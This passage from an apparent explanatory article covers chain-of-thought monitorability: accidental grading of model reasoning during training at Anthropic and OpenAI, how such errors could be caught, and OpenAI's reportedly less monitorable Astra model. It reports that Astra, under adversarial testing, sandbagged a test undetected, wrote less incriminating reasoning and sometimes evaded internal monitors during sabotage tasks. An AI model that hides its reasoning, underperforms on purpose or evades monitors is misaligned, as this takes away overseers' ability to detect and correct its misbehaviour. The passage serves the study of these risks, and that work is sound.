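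That discussion followed *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post that criticises the company for letting this happen more than once. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because the company hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. Commenters added that Opus 4.7 was affected in 7.8% of episodes, and Opus 4.8 much less.

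The post's authors think that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the larger error. The arithmetic supports them. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. For that, they suggest an automatic test that changes the chain of thought, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the reward changes.

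Co-author Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that these accidents are the main problem. He guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish sharply between thinking and output. Training that improves the output would then also affect the thinking, much like the generalization described in the ICLR paper. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle whether he is right.

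The same post praises OpenAI for seeming to keep its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI has since reported a similar accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, the language models that scored transcripts had access to the chain of thought. The review examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not damage monitorability and mostly supports the company's analysis.

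If that is right, limited accidental grading may do little harm, which would fit OpenAI's earlier finding that light pressure can be tolerable. But these were accidents, not tests of how much pressure is safe. The effect presumably depends on what the graders checked for as well as how often they had access to the reasoning.

### A less monitorable model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and warned that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its own chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

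OpenAI tested Astra in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where researchers encouraged it to evade monitoring. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card's explanation that a decrease means the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Under adversarial conditions, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks it had been given.

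OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It takes this as a sign that evasion may be a risk mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. This is what we would expect from Korbak and colleagues' argument about working memory.

Astra behaves better than its predecessor by OpenAI's other measures. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is an improvement if the flags were based on what the model did. To the extent that they were based on its written reasoning, Astra could also have received fewer flags because it wrote down less of its misbehaviour.

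OpenAI's overview doesn't explain why monitorability fell. It describes preserving monitorability as a core goal of the company's research, but in Astra's case that goal did not prevent a decline. The case isn't evidence that outcome training or accidental grading caused the decline. Better control over the chain of thought might simply come with greater general ability, but OpenAI hasn't shown that either.

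Outsiders have also discussed the model's design as a possible cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes how the reported use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed AI safety experts. The technique could let a model do more of its reasoning before it has to write anything down. The experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy it and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily claiming that it had made Astra harder to monitor.

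The Frontier Model Forum had recommended that, all else equal, developers prefer designs in which long reasoning must pass through the chain of thought, until other methods give similar insight into what a model is doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. He wrote that even if OpenAI went no further with such designs, "others might".
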